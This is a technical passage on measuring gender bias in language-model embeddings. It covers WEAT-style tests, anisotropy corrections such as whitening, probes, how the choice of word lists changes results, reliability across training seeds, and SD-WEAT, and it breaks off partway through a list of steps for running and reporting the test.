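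By 2022, published results for the same few models contradicted one another. Husse and Spitz re-ran all four methods and traced part of the confusion to a programming error. For ELMo, the SEAT code retrieved vectors for characters instead of tokens. Tan and Celis had built on that code and inherited the mistake.

The table shows their results for careers and family, with the originally published effect sizes in brackets.

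| Model | SEAT (sentence vector) | Tan and Celis (word vector) | CEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | 1.38 (−0.38) | 1.41 (−0.10) | 1.43 (1.31) |
| BERT | 1.05 (−0.34) | 0.47 (0.67) | 0.35 (0.41) |
| GPT-2 | 0.10 | 0.12 (0.39) | 0.03 (0.34) |
| OPT | 1.29 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| BLOOM | 0.09 | −0.02 | 0.00 |

After the correction, ELMo went from the least biased model to the most biased, and all three methods gave this result. A bug had caused the earlier low score, though Tan and Celis had suggested a reasonable explanation, the way ELMo handles unfamiliar names. ELMo's effect size on the flower test was an early sign of the problem. It was 0.42 with the faulty code and 1.18 without it.

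For the other models, much of the disagreement remained. OPT, a decoder-only model that Meta released in 2022, scored 1.29 with SEAT and 0.26 with CEAT on the same word lists. Across eight tests, two of them on gender, scores from sentence vectors and word vectors correlated at 0.84 in ELMo but −0.44 in BERT. Husse and Spitz attribute the change in BERT's score from −0.34 to 1.05 to cleaned-up templates and a different version of the model. They describe the changes in CEAT as marginal, although GPT-2's score fell from 0.34 to 0.03. If such changes in method can move a score by more than one point, small differences between models in any single study mean very little.

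Husse and Spitz also varied one choice at a time. Sentence vectors gave smaller effects than word vectors, and the effects were significant less often, so Husse and Spitz recommend word vectors. In models more sensitive to context, templates gave fewer significant effects than Reddit comments, but the effects were larger on average. To represent gender, they prefer terms such as "woman" to first names, because first names also suggest age, religion and ethnicity.

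Husse and Spitz found that cosine similarity gave more significant results than probabilities, the opposite of what Kurita and colleagues found. The log-probability score depended heavily on the word lists. For careers and family, it was 0.54 with a shortened list and 1.00 with the full one. Some rare words also had probabilities too small for the computer to represent. Husse and Spitz consider the cosine methods more robust, although they compared them with only one probability method.

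### Defaults for a decoder-only chat model

No study has yet compared all these choices on gender tests in current chat models. The defaults below come mostly from research into word meaning in general, so the last column lists a variation to report alongside each default. If the sign of the effect changes between the default and the variation, the result depends on the extraction method and is weak evidence about the model.

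| Choice | Default | Also report |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | The middle layer, chosen in advance | Layers at 25%, 75% and 100% of the depth |
| Vector | The word's own, not the sentence's | – |
| Split words | Average over the word's tokens | The last token, and the number of split words in each set |
| Context | Average over about 50 real sentences that don't begin with the word | One template with the word near the end |
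| Correction | Subtract the average vector before computing cosines, as Schiekiera and colleagues do | Uncorrected cosines |
| Check on the vectors | The test on flowers and insects | – |
| Embedding model instead of a chat model | Its output, with the same prefix for every word | The bare word |

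## Correcting for the uneven geometry of the vectors

In many language models, the vectors are concentrated in a few directions, a property called anisotropy, so even unrelated words have a high cosine similarity. In GPT-2's final layer, Ono and colleagues found that randomly sampled vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.997, with a standard deviation of 0.003. An association test on such vectors has to rely on differences in the third decimal place. Several corrections exist, and they can lead to different conclusions about the same model.

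### How crowding distorts the score

The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. If we add 5 as a third entry to each, they become (1, 0, 5) and (0, 1, 5). Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives 25, and each vector has length √26, so the cosine is 25/26, or about 0.96. The difference between the vectors is the same as before, but the large entry they share raises their cosine almost to 1.

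In this simple case, suppose every word starts with a vector of length 1 and gains the same perpendicular component of length 5. Each cosine c becomes (c + 25)/26. The effect size d would not change, because the 25 cancels in the association score and dividing every score by 26 does not affect d.

Real models don't give every word the same share of the common direction. Let p be a word's cosine with that direction, which is 5/√26, or 0.98, for both vectors in the example. The cosine between two words is the product of their p values plus a remainder r from all the other directions. The association score therefore has two parts:

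s(w, A, B) = p_w × (mean p over A − mean p over B) + (mean r(w, a) over A − mean r(w, b) over B)

The first part depends only on how far each word points in the common direction. It has no effect on d if all the target words have the same p, or if the male and female terms have the same average p. Otherwise it can widen or narrow the gap between the target sets.

Suppose the average p is 0.98 for maths words, 0.96 for arts words, 0.92 for male terms and 0.97 for female terms. The common direction then adds (0.98 − 0.96) × (0.92 − 0.97), or −0.001, to the gap between maths and arts. This is small, but crowding also shrinks the genuine associations. A gap of 0.01 towards men in the other directions would shrink to about 0.0008, because so little of each vector's length lies there. The total is negative, so the test would show maths as associated with women. If the male and female p values were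 swapped, the common direction would instead roughly double the gap towards men.

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, documented the crowding of word vectors in ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. In GPT-2, the average cosine between random words was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and rose to almost 1 in the last layer. Ethayarajh corrected his measures by subtracting this average. Doing the same for WEAT would not change the association score, because a constant subtracted from every cosine cancels out, so the correction has to change the vectors themselves.

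Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced the crowding to a few dimensions, meaning single positions in a vector's list of numbers. In GPT-2's last layer, three of the 768 dimensions accounted for 97% of the average cosine. They also checked whether these dimensions determine which words look similar, since a large but constant number would raise every cosine without changing the ranking much. In BERT's second-to-last layer, removing one dimension changed the ranking almost completely, and the new cosines explained less than 5% of the variance in the old ones. In GloVe, the new cosines still explained 93% after five dimensions were removed. The dimensions that dominated cosine similarity were not the ones that most affected the models' predictions when set to zero. A cosine-based test on such a layer can therefore depend mostly on a few numbers that have little effect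 on the model's behaviour.

### ZCA whitening

Ono and colleagues propose rescaling the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction, a procedure known as whitening. (ML-EAT, a more detailed version of the association test, flags crowded models but does not correct them.) Their variant, zero-phase component analysis or ZCA, works as follows:

1. Collect up to 100,000 reference vectors x₁, …, x_n. For GloVe and word2vec these come from the vocabulary, and for the other models from sentences in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles.
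2. Compute their mean, μ = (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢ, and their covariance matrix, C = (1/(n − 1)) Σᵢ (xᵢ − μ)(xᵢ − μ)ᵀ. The matrix contains the variance of each dimension and the covariance of each pair.
3. Decompose the matrix as C = UΛUᵀ. The columns of U are perpendicular directions, called principal components, and Λ holds the variance along each.
4. Compute the whitening matrix W = U(Λ + εI)^(−1/2)Uᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. The small constant ε, set to 0.001, prevents division by numbers close to zero.
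5. Replace the vector x of every word in the test with W(x − μ), and run WEAT as usual.

Apart from ε, this subtracts the average vector and then divides by the standard deviation along each principal component. A direction with a variance of 100 shrinks tenfold, while one with a variance of 0.01 grows about tenfold.

A tester should set ε well below the typical variance in the model being tested, which can be very small if the model returns vectors of length 1. The variances of such vectors add up to at most 1, so with 1,024 dimensions the average variance is below 0.001, and an ε of 0.001 would undo much of the whitening.

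Ono and colleagues chose ZCA because it moves the vectors less than any other whitening method. The choice makes no difference to an association test, because whitening methods that use the same covariance matrix differ only by a rotation or reflection, which leaves every cosine unchanged. Evidence about other forms of whitening therefore also applies to ZCA.

### What whitening did to the gender tests

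Ono and colleagues ran all ten of the original association tests on seven models, before and after whitening. The models were GloVe, word2vec, BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and two SimCSE models, which are versions of BERT and RoBERTa with further training that spreads their vectors out. For the five newer models, they took each word's vector from the final layer and averaged it over up to 20 sentences.

Of the 70 results, 12 lost significance at the 0.05 level and 10 gained it, for a total of 22 changes (31%). The table shows the effect sizes for the three gender tests before and after whitening, and marks the results whose significance changed.

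| Model | Average cosine before | Careers and family | Maths and arts | Science and arts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.059 | 1.89 → 1.81 | 0.97 → 0.09 (lost) | 1.14 → 0.59 (lost) |
| GloVe | 0.192 | 1.72 → 1.63 | 1.28 → 1.27 | 1.09 → 0.94 |
| SimCSE-BERT | 0.386 | 1.55 → 1.12 | 0.47 → 1.18 (gained) | 0.59 → 0.98 (gained) |
| SimCSE-RoBERTa | 0.475 | 1.61 → 0.99 | 0.10 → 0.52 | 0.00 → 0.70 |
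| BERT | 0.821 | 0.99 → 1.21 | 1.54 → 1.51 | 0.48 → 1.15 (gained) |
| RoBERTa | 0.954 | 1.44 → 1.17 | 0.03 → 0.68 | −0.28 → 0.50 |
| GPT-2 | 0.997 | 0.30 → 0.59 | −0.58 → 0.69 | −0.54 → 0.81 |

Whitening reduced all six effects in word2vec and GloVe but increased 11 of the 15 in the other models. It did not change whether the test on careers and family was significant in any model. After whitening, all 21 effects were in the stereotyped direction.

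Counting changes in significance understates some shifts. GPT-2's score on the science test moved by 1.35 and changed sign, but it counts as stable because its new p-value is 0.053. On the other hand, word2vec's two losses of significance come from overlapping word lists, so they amount to little more than one finding.

### Truer or only different

Ono and colleagues argue that cosine similarity is reliable only when the vectors vary about equally in all directions. But equal variance is not enough to make a score accurate, since vectors of random numbers also have it and contain no meaning. A direction may have a high variance because it separates words in an important way, for instance people from objects, and gender could be such a direction. Whitening gives it no more weight than a direction that contains mostly noise.

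After whitening, the average cosine was between 0.001 and 0.040 in all seven models. Whitening is designed to bring the average close to zero, so this only checks the arithmetic. A better test is to compare cosines with human similarity ratings, which Ono and colleagues did on two sets of word pairs, WordSim-353 and SimLex-999, and one set of sentence pairs.

The evidence for whitening GPT-2's vectors is strong. Whitening raised their correlation with human ratings from 0.26 to 0.62 on WordSim-353 and from 0.10 to 0.41 on SimLex-999. The score on the harmless test of flowers and insects rose from 0.25 to 1.13, and on a similar test of musical instruments and weapons from −0.87 to 1.05. The uncorrected vectors failed both of these tests, so their negative gender scores should not count as evidence.

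The case for whitening word2vec is weak. Its vectors were the least crowded of any model's to begin with, and whitening did not clearly improve them. Their correlation fell from 0.69 to 0.66 on WordSim-353 and rose from 0.44 to 0.47 on SimLex-999. Whitening cut the effect size for maths from 0.97 to 0.09, but these results give no reason to prefer the lower figure. In SimCSE-RoBERTa, whitening reduced the effect size for instruments and weapons from 1.47 to 0.15, which looks like the loss of a real association.

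The amount of crowding also poorly predicts how much the results will change. The correction changed the significance of one test out of ten for RoBERTa, which had an average cosine of 0.954, and three for word2vec. Ono and colleagues suggest that the outcome depends on where each test's words lie relative to the dominant directions, but they did not test this.

They acknowledge that another reference corpus or another ε might give different scores. Another problem is that they estimated the covariance from sentences but tested word vectors averaged over several contexts, which may vary differently. They recommend reporting both corrected and uncorrected scores. Where these conflict, the similarity benchmarks and harmless tests help decide which to trust, though a model can rank general similarities well and still represent gender inaccurately.

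### Crowding in recent models

None of the seven models has more than 12 layers, and the newest type dates from 2021. Researchers have since examined the geometry of larger models, but mostly for purposes other than gender tests.

The vectors in some of these models are just as crowded together. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) studied how models represent ten languages. At the layer where the languages overlapped most, the average cosine was 0.99 in both Qwen3-8B and SmolLM3-3B, and two principal components held 98% of the variance. In layers of this kind, a simple classifier could not identify a token's language from the dominant components, but it was 96% to 99% accurate using all the others. Information about gender could likewise lie in directions that barely affect the cosine.

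The same two model families were the best at applying what they had learned in English to other languages. Holmström and colleagues conclude that crowding is a problem for some measurements but not for the model.

The vectors are less crowded in some other models. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compared the last hidden states of different prompts and found average cosines of around 0.2 for a Llama and a Mistral model, but 0.8 for Pythia. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found values above 0.90 for unrelated questions in several Qwen models. Similarity also varies by layer. In the Llama models that *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) examined, the similarity between words jumped at the second layer and then declined.

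A tester therefore has to measure the crowding in the model and layer being tested. The average cosine of a few thousand random pairs of vectors is a start, but it cannot distinguish a shift from a concentration of variance. If all the vectors are shifted the same way, the average cosine is high even when they spread evenly around their mean. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) pairs the average cosine with IsoScore, which measures how evenly the vectors use the available dimensions and is unaffected by such a shift. Subtracting the mean corrects a shift but not a concentration of variance.

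### Removing one direction or a few

Milder corrections leave most of the geometry unchanged, and the mildest just subtracts the mean vector. *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (Ren, Sun and Liang, 2025) compared this with several other corrections on five embedding models and hundreds of tasks, such as search and classification. One alternative removes only the part of each vector that lies along the mean direction. Another, all-but-the-top, subtracts the mean and then removes the strongest principal components.

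Removing a single direction by either method raised the average score by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points in the two models with the longest mean vectors, and made almost no difference in the model with the shortest. Full whitening lowered the score in all five models, by 0.6 to 5.2 points. The score dropped most in the model with the longest mean vector, where a correction seemed most necessary. These tasks don't measure word associations, but the result is a good reason not to whiten a dedicated embedding model by default.

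If every vector has length 1, the average cosine between random texts is the square of the mean vector's length. The mean vectors in this comparison ranged from 0.19 to 0.85 in length, which corresponds to average cosines of about 0.04 to 0.72.

*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) helps to explain when removing directions is worthwhile. Parupudi tested 19 models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and called a model crowded if one dimension held more than 1% of the total variance. In the nine crowded models, removing the top ten principal components raised the average correlation between cosines and the benchmark labels from 0.32 to 0.42. In the other ten models, it lowered the correlation by 0.014 because their leading directions contained useful information. As a control, Parupudi removed ten random directions from the crowded models, which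 had little effect.

Most of the dedicated embedding models had well-spread vectors, but E5-Mistral-7B's were crowded together even though its developers had trained it for cosine similarity. Measuring the variance is therefore safer than inferring the spread from the type of model.

Parupudi also tried replacing cosine similarity while leaving the vectors unchanged. One option ranks the numbers within each vector and correlates the two vectors' rankings, so an enormous value counts only as the highest rank. In the crowded models, this raised the correlation with the labels by 0.053 on average. It needs no reference sample, and a tester could use it instead of cosine in the WEAT formulas, although Parupudi did not try it on association tests.

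As with the choice of layer, the tester should choose a correction before seeing any gender score, using the variance, a similarity benchmark and the flower test. For most models, a reasonable order is to subtract the mean first, remove top components only if the variance is still concentrated, and use whitening as a further check.

### Trained directions and probes

A more radical alternative is to drop cosine similarity and look for the direction in which the model separates the two attribute sets. The difference from WEAT is smaller than it sounds. If ŵ is a word's vector scaled to length 1, and â and b̂ are the averages of the scaled male and female vectors, the association score is

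s(w, A, B) = ŵ · (â − b̂)

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding. WEAT thus already projects each word onto a direction, the difference between two averages. Whitening changes that direction in much the same way as linear discriminant analysis, a classical method for separating two groups. A probe goes further and learns the direction from labelled examples.

In *Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider cosine similarity unreliable when a model's vectors are crowded together. They instead train a linear classifier to separate the 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words from the original WEAT, and project other vectors onto the resulting direction. They then compare groups with the formula for d, using the projections in place of association scores.

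In a space with thousands of dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always separate 50 points, however they are labeled, so separating the 50 training words shows little by itself. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared the projections with human ratings of how pleasant words are. The correlations, computed from each word's last token, were between 0.84 and 0.87 for two Llama models and a Mistral model, and 0.75 for Qwen2.5-7B. Using the first token instead lowered the correlation to 0.37 in Qwen2.5-7B and in one of the Llama models.

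Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Do Llamas Really Think?*, compared a probe directly with WEAT on 13 language models of 6 to 70 billion parameters. They asked each model which of two words is more positive and recorded the hidden states of both, h₁ and h₂. The probe learns a vector θ that predicts the preferred word:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ · (h₁ − h₂)

P is the probability that the first word is preferred. The training labels were the model's own answers for seven models and came from people for the other six. The material was harmless and consisted of moral and immoral actions, positive and negative emotions, and larger and smaller numbers.

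The probe's error rate was 27% lower than WEAT's, and its accuracy was 4.4 percentage points higher. The advantage was largest for numbers, which WEAT handles poorly because six is large next to one but small next to a hundred. When Tang and colleagues trained the probe on one kind of material and tested it on another, its lead shrank, with 93% accuracy against WEAT's 91%. They used the standard WEAT, so a simple correction such as subtracting the mean might close some of the gap.

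They then applied the probes to 100 job titles with "female" or "male" in front, such as "female CEO" and "male CEO". In 8 of the 13 models, the female versions scored as more positive. This does not contradict the WEAT results on careers, because a model can represent women in a job as more pleasant and still associate the job with men.

To test whether maths words are more strongly associated with male terms than arts words are, a tester would train a probe on male and female terms and apply it to both sets of words. A probe that separates "he" from "she" may have learned something specific to pronouns, and its output for "algebra" could then mean very little. The tester should therefore first check that the probe correctly classifies gendered words outside its training set, such as kinship terms if it was trained on pronouns and names. Even a probe that passes this check can pick up information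 the model never uses, because training searches for any direction that separates the labels.

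## Choosing the word lists and checking that the score repeats

An association test needs words to stand for women and men, and different choices can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. In one set of word2vec vectors, "surgeon" is more strongly associated with men when the test uses "she" and "he", but with women when it uses "woman" and "man". Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020) found many such reversals in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*. Testers therefore need to check whether a score holds after reasonable changes to the word lists and, where possible, after retraining the model.

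### Swapping one gendered pair for another

Zhang and colleagues scored 320 job titles in the word2vec vectors that Google had trained on news. They repeated the scoring with ten gendered pairs, including she/he, woman/man, Mary/John and gal/guy, and with three rules:

- The cosine rule subtracts a title's cosine with one gendered word from its cosine with the other. This is the association score s(w, A, B) with a single word in each attribute set.
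- The relational inner product association (RIPA) projects the title's vector w onto the difference between the two gendered vectors x and y: w · (x − y) / ‖x − y‖.
- The neighbourhood bias metric (NBM) takes the title's 100 nearest neighbours among gender-neutral words, subtracts the number leaning towards men from the number leaning towards women, and divides by 100.

Only about a quarter of the job titles leaned the same way with all ten pairs under the cosine rule or RIPA, and fewer than 15% did under NBM. Zhang and colleagues also computed kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.45 for the cosine rule, 0.42 for RIPA and 0.29 for NBM.

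Some reversals are harmless, because a tiny change can flip the sign of a score near zero. But the sizes of the scores changed too. Zhang and colleagues compared these changes with the standard deviation of the scores of about 48,000 common words. On average, changing the pair moved a title's cosine score by more than one standard deviation in 69% of cases, compared with 66% for RIPA and 71% for NBM.

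They then made changes that should matter even less, such as capitalising the gendered pair or making the job title plural. With she/he and the cosine rule, "surgeon" leaned towards men and "surgeons" towards women. They also checked whether the scores matched the gender of animal names such as "lioness" and "rooster", and whether they matched a 1974 psychological inventory that lists traits such as "compassionate" as feminine and "assertive" as masculine. The table shows kappa under the cosine rule for five of the pairs.

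| Pair | Capitalising the pair | Making the job title plural | Animal names | Stereotyped traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| she/he | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| woman/man | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| mother/father | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Mary/John | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.54 | −0.03 |
| gal/guy | 0.03 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Mean of all ten pairs | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.17 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that neutral pairs of linguistic opposites, such as she/he and woman/man, are the most robust. The table supports this for capitalisation and, less clearly, for plurals. But woman/man did hardly better than chance on the traits. News text may not follow a list of stereotypes from the 1970s, so a mismatch there is not necessarily a measurement error. The animal names are also an imperfect standard, because "lion" can refer to either sex.

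The pairs disagree because the difference between "she" and "he" does not point in quite the same direction as the difference between "Mary" and "John". The average cosine between two such differences was 0.5, which is high compared with 0.00 for random words but is still an angle of 60 degrees, so a job title can easily lie on the male side of one direction and the female side of another.

The original gender tests use eight terms for each gender, and averaging over them cancels some of the quirks of individual pairs. The single-pair figures therefore probably overstate how unstable a full test would be, but they apply directly to studies that define gender by she/he alone.

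### Picking words to get a result

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) showed in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* how a tester could get a desired result by choosing the attribute words. When they compared "door" with "curtain" using "masculine" and "feminine" as the attribute words, "door" scored as more male. When they used "man" and "woman" instead, "door" scored as more female. The effect size was 2.0 in both tests.

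The effect sizes are so large because each target set contains only one word. The difference between two scores is always twice their standard deviation, so d is 2 or −2 however small the difference. In a comparison of "dog" and "cat" using "womanly" and "manly", a difference of 0.001 was enough to produce an effect size this large.

Ethayarajh and colleagues describe the results for "door" as highly significant, with p = 0. But there are only two ways to divide two words into two sets, so a permutation test that counts the real division cannot give a p-value below 0.5. Longer target lists prevent this trick, but a tester can still try several lists of gendered words and report the one with the most striking result.

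Ethayarajh and colleagues also prove that, in word2vec and GloVe, a neutral word can get a non-zero association score just because the male and female terms differ in frequency. They consider WEAT the wrong measure for such vectors and propose RIPA instead, partly because they expected it to be robust to a change of word pair, for example from man/woman to king/queen. When Zhang and colleagues made this change, 91 of the 320 job titles switched direction. RIPA and the cosine rule agreed closely when they used the same pair, with an average kappa of 0.83. The choice of words therefore mattered more than the choice between these two formulas.

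Researchers who reuse word lists carelessly can end up with unsuitable ones without intending to manipulate anything. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 word lists from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias. Seven of the papers reused lists from earlier bias research, seven extracted words from a body of text, and six borrowed from psychology or other social sciences. Other sources included the researchers' own judgement, dictionaries, crowd workers and census data. Antoniak and Mimno could not find the full list for one paper, and for several it was unclear which list belonged to which experiment.

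Some lists contain words that partly build in the association being tested. A list for domestic work contained "mom" and "mum", which are words for women. A list of unpleasant words contained "cancer", which some texts may mention more often in connection with one group. "Einstein" and "Shakespeare" in the original science and arts lists raise a similar problem, and *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2023) leaves both out of its tests of individual words.

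Antoniak and Mimno also imagined a scholar asking whether book reviews portray women more negatively in one genre than in another. They trained embeddings on reviews of romance novels and on reviews of history and biography, then measured how close six published lists of female words lay to unpleasant words. The lists gave similar results for romance but very different ones for history and biography, so the scholar's conclusion would depend on the list. One of the six consists of words such as "baker", "counselor" and "nanny", which are not gendered, so some of the variation may arise because that list measures something else. A replication, *[Re] Badder Seeds* (2022), again found highly inconsistent scores for lists meant to represent the same category.

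For some methods, how the words are paired also matters. One common method subtracts each male word's vector from that of its female partner and finds the main direction of the differences. With the usual pairs, Antoniak and Mimno found one dominant direction that roughly separated male from female words. When they shuffled the partners, no single direction dominated. WEAT averages over each whole set, so shuffling doesn't change its score, but matching the two lists is still worthwhile because if the female list contains "mother" and the male list has no "father", the score will reflect parenthood as well as gender.

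### Why no single score is enough

*Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* (Schröder, Schulz and colleagues, 2021) sets out two formal requirements for a bias score. A score is "trustworthy" if it shows no bias only when every word in the test is equally close to both groups. It is "magnitude-comparable" if its highest and lowest possible values do not depend on the attribute words, which is necessary for comparing models.

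Of WEAT's two scores, only the association score is trustworthy and only the effect size is magnitude-comparable. The effect size is not trustworthy partly because it misses what Schröder and colleagues call skew, in which the target words are on average closer to one set of attribute words than to the other.

Schröder and colleagues use occupations in BERT to illustrate the weakness of the effect size. Comparing "footballer" and "bishop" with "hairdresser" and "sociologist" gave d = 1.73. They then replaced "bishop" with "lawmaker" and "sociologist" with "nurse", which they describe as more strongly stereotyped, and report that d fell to almost exactly zero. This cannot be right as described, because d is at least 1.15 (with the population standard deviation) whenever both words in one set score higher than both words in the other.

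The effect size d can fall even when the gap between the two word sets grows. Suppose two male-leaning words score 0.05 each and two female-leaning words score −0.05 each, which gives d = 2. If one male-leaning word rises to 0.15 and one female-leaning word falls to −0.15, the gap between the sets' average scores doubles, but d falls to 1.79 because the scores within each set now differ.

Unlike Ethayarajh and colleagues, Schröder and colleagues see no reason to abandon cosine similarity. Programs that cluster documents or estimate text similarity often use cosines directly, so an association measured with cosines is relevant to what those programs do.

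### Seeds, rules and words

A measurement is reliable if it gives consistent results when nothing relevant has changed. In *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021) distinguished three kinds of reliability. They trained 32 models for each combination of algorithm (word2vec or GloVe) and text collection (two from Reddit and one from Wikipedia). The models in each set differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. They scored words with 23 gendered word pairs and the same three rules as Zhang and colleagues.

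| Kind of reliability | What varies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Test-retest reliability | 32 random seeds | Intraclass correlation above 0.6 for most words and pairs |
| Inter-rater consistency | Three scoring rules | Low for most words and pairs |
| Internal consistency | Eight target words in a list, or 23 gendered pairs | Cronbach's alpha of 0.7 or more for most lists and for the set of pairs |

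The intraclass correlation is roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between the things being measured rather than from repeating the measurement. By convention, values from 0.5 to 0.75 are moderate and values above 0.9 are excellent. For word2vec trained on Wikipedia, 0.01% of 10,000 common words had values below 0.5, compared with 0.1% of the full vocabulary. Singular pairs such as boy/girl were more reliable across random seeds than plural pairs such as boys/girls.

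Although the scoring rules agreed poorly by intraclass correlation, their scores for target words still correlated at 0.92 for the cosine rule and RIPA, 0.90 for the cosine rule and NBM, and 0.84 for RIPA and NBM. Rules can rank words similarly and still give scores of very different sizes, which lowers the intraclass correlation but not the ordinary correlation. Researchers can cautiously compare rankings from different rules, but not the scores themselves.

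Cronbach's alpha measures whether several items rise and fall together, and it increases with the number of items. If the items vary equally, 23 gendered pairs reach an alpha of 0.7 with an average correlation of only 0.09 between pairs, and eight target words reach it with an average correlation of 0.23. An alpha of 0.7 is therefore compatible with the frequent reversals that Zhang and colleagues found. The average of many pairs can be fairly dependable even when individual pairs disagree a great deal, which is a good reason to use many pairs.

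For a list of target words, alpha has an unusual meaning in this study. The arts list gets a high alpha if switching from one gendered pair to another shifts the gender associations of "poetry" and "dance" in the same direction, even if their overall associations differ. Alpha also depended on the training text. The maths list was consistent in embeddings trained on a Reddit forum about science, but much less so in those trained on a forum about history.

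*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) tested directly how the seed affects WEAT by training twenty word2vec models on news and Wikipedia, changing only the seed. All the models scored between 76.2% and 76.7% on a standard test of analogies. The gender associations were strong and consistent across the models, but on the three tests about race, the seed often determined whether an association was statistically significant. Similar performance on a general benchmark therefore does not guarantee similar associations. The researchers add that other training texts might make different tests sensitive to the seed, so the gender tests may not give consistent results in models trained on other texts.

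The seed also matters in masked language models such as BERT. *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models* (2022) reports that bias scores for individual professions correlated at only about 0.60 between training runs with different seeds. These scores came from probabilities in template sentences, not from cosines, and some of the disagreement may be noise from the templates. Testers usually cannot retrain a large chat model to check the effect of the seed, so their result applies to that particular model. Another training run on the same data might have given a different result.

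### SD-WEAT

Gray, Milanova and Wu (2024), in *Enhancing Bias Assessment for Complex Term Groups in Language Embedding Models*, tried to make the score less dependent on any one grouping of the attribute words. Their SD-WEAT works as follows:

1. Keep the two target sets, and pool the two attribute sets into one list. For the maths test, the pool contains all the male and female terms.
2. Draw four words at random from the pool and split them into two new attribute sets of two words each.
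3. Compute the effect size d with these sets.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 100 effect sizes. Their standard deviation is the SD-WEAT score.
5. As a control, draw the four words from GloVe's general vocabulary instead. Gray and colleagues did this 10,000 times, in 100 groups of 100, which gave 100 control scores with mean μ and standard deviation σ.
6. Compute z = (SD-WEAT score − μ) / σ, and a one-sided p-value from z.

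If the target sets differ in their association with gender, a draw of two male terms against two female terms gives a large positive or negative d, depending on the order. These extremes widen the spread of d. The method doesn't require sorting the attribute words into two groups, so it can also handle several ethnic or age groups at once.

Across the ten original tests on GloVe, the SD-WEAT scores correlated with the ordinary effect sizes at r = 0.786. This correlation is based on only ten tests and depends heavily on the careers and family test, which has the highest score on both measures. Without that test, the published scores correlate at about 0.57.

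The two methods disagree on most of the gender tests. The table gives their scores, with p-values in brackets.

| Test | GloVe, WEAT | GloVe, SD-WEAT | BERT, WEAT | BERT, SD-WEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careers and family | 1.81 (<0.001) | 1.35 (<0.001) | 0.02 (0.48) | 0.17 (>0.99) |
| Maths and arts | 1.06 (0.02) | 0.69 (>0.99) | −0.63 (0.90) | 0.42 (>0.99) |
| Science and arts | 1.24 (0.005) | 0.78 (0.28) | −0.06 (0.56) | 0.15 (>0.99) |

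In GloVe, the gender associations for maths and science are significant with WEAT but not with SD-WEAT. One reason is that SD-WEAT's control requires gendered words to separate maths from arts more than random words do. Random words can differ in topic, and topic may separate school subjects better than gender does, so failing this control doesn't show that there is no gender association.

Another reason is that most draws contain little contrast between men and women. With eight male and eight female terms in the pool, only about one draw in seven compares two male terms with two female ones. More than a third have no gender contrast, because both sets have the same mix of male and female terms. The score also depends on differences other than gender, such as that between "brother" and "he", so it does not isolate gender.

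SD-WEAT also discards the direction of the bias, so a model that associates maths with women could score as high as one that associates it with men. Swapping the two attribute sets turns each d into −d, which leaves the standard deviation unchanged. In the table, maths leans towards men in GloVe and slightly towards women in BERT, but the SD-WEAT scores of 0.69 and 0.42 don't show this difference.

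Gray and colleagues also tested how much the scores vary between training runs. They took three random samples of Wikipedia, each with 1% of its articles. On each sample, they trained three models with different seeds for each of four methods: word2vec, GloVe, BERT and fastText, which is similar to word2vec but also uses parts of words. For every method, SD-WEAT varied less than WEAT across the nine models. FastText was the most stable, and GloVe was less stable than word2vec, although an earlier study with a similar design had found word2vec the least stable of the three.

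Some of the lower variation, which Gray and colleagues consider a major strength, may come from discarding the sign, because an effect that flips between 0.5 and −0.5 from run to run can have an almost constant SD-WEAT score. The comparison also gives no separate figures for female and male terms, so a method could look stable even if its vectors for one gender changed more than those for the other.

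*Benchmarking bias in embeddings of healthcare AI models* (2025) applied SD-WEAT to associations of medical conditions with sex and ethnicity. It reports that models trained on biomedical text "better capture" the disparities in medicine than general-purpose models do. Gray's doctoral dissertation, *Sd-Weat* (2024), describes a similar finding about BioBERT, a biomedical version of BERT, as "significant biases". Either description could be right, depending on the condition. An association between women and ovarian cancer is medical knowledge, while one between women and anxiety could partly reflect how doctors have diagnosed women. An unsigned score doesn't show which sex a model associates with a condition, so researchers also need a signed score for each condition.

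### A procedure for running and reporting the test

The following steps address the problems above and keep the direction of the association.

1. **Fix the lists in advance.** Write down what each list is supposed to represent and where it comes from, and publish every word. Remove words that already contain the expected answer, such as "mum" in a list about housework. Choose at least one alternative list for women and men before computing any score, and report its result whatever it is.
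2. **Use matched pairs.** Give each female term a male counterpart that differs only in gender and has a similar frequency. Singular pairs such as she/he and woman/man are a good core, but use several, since no single pair is dependable. Keep capitalisation the same throughout.
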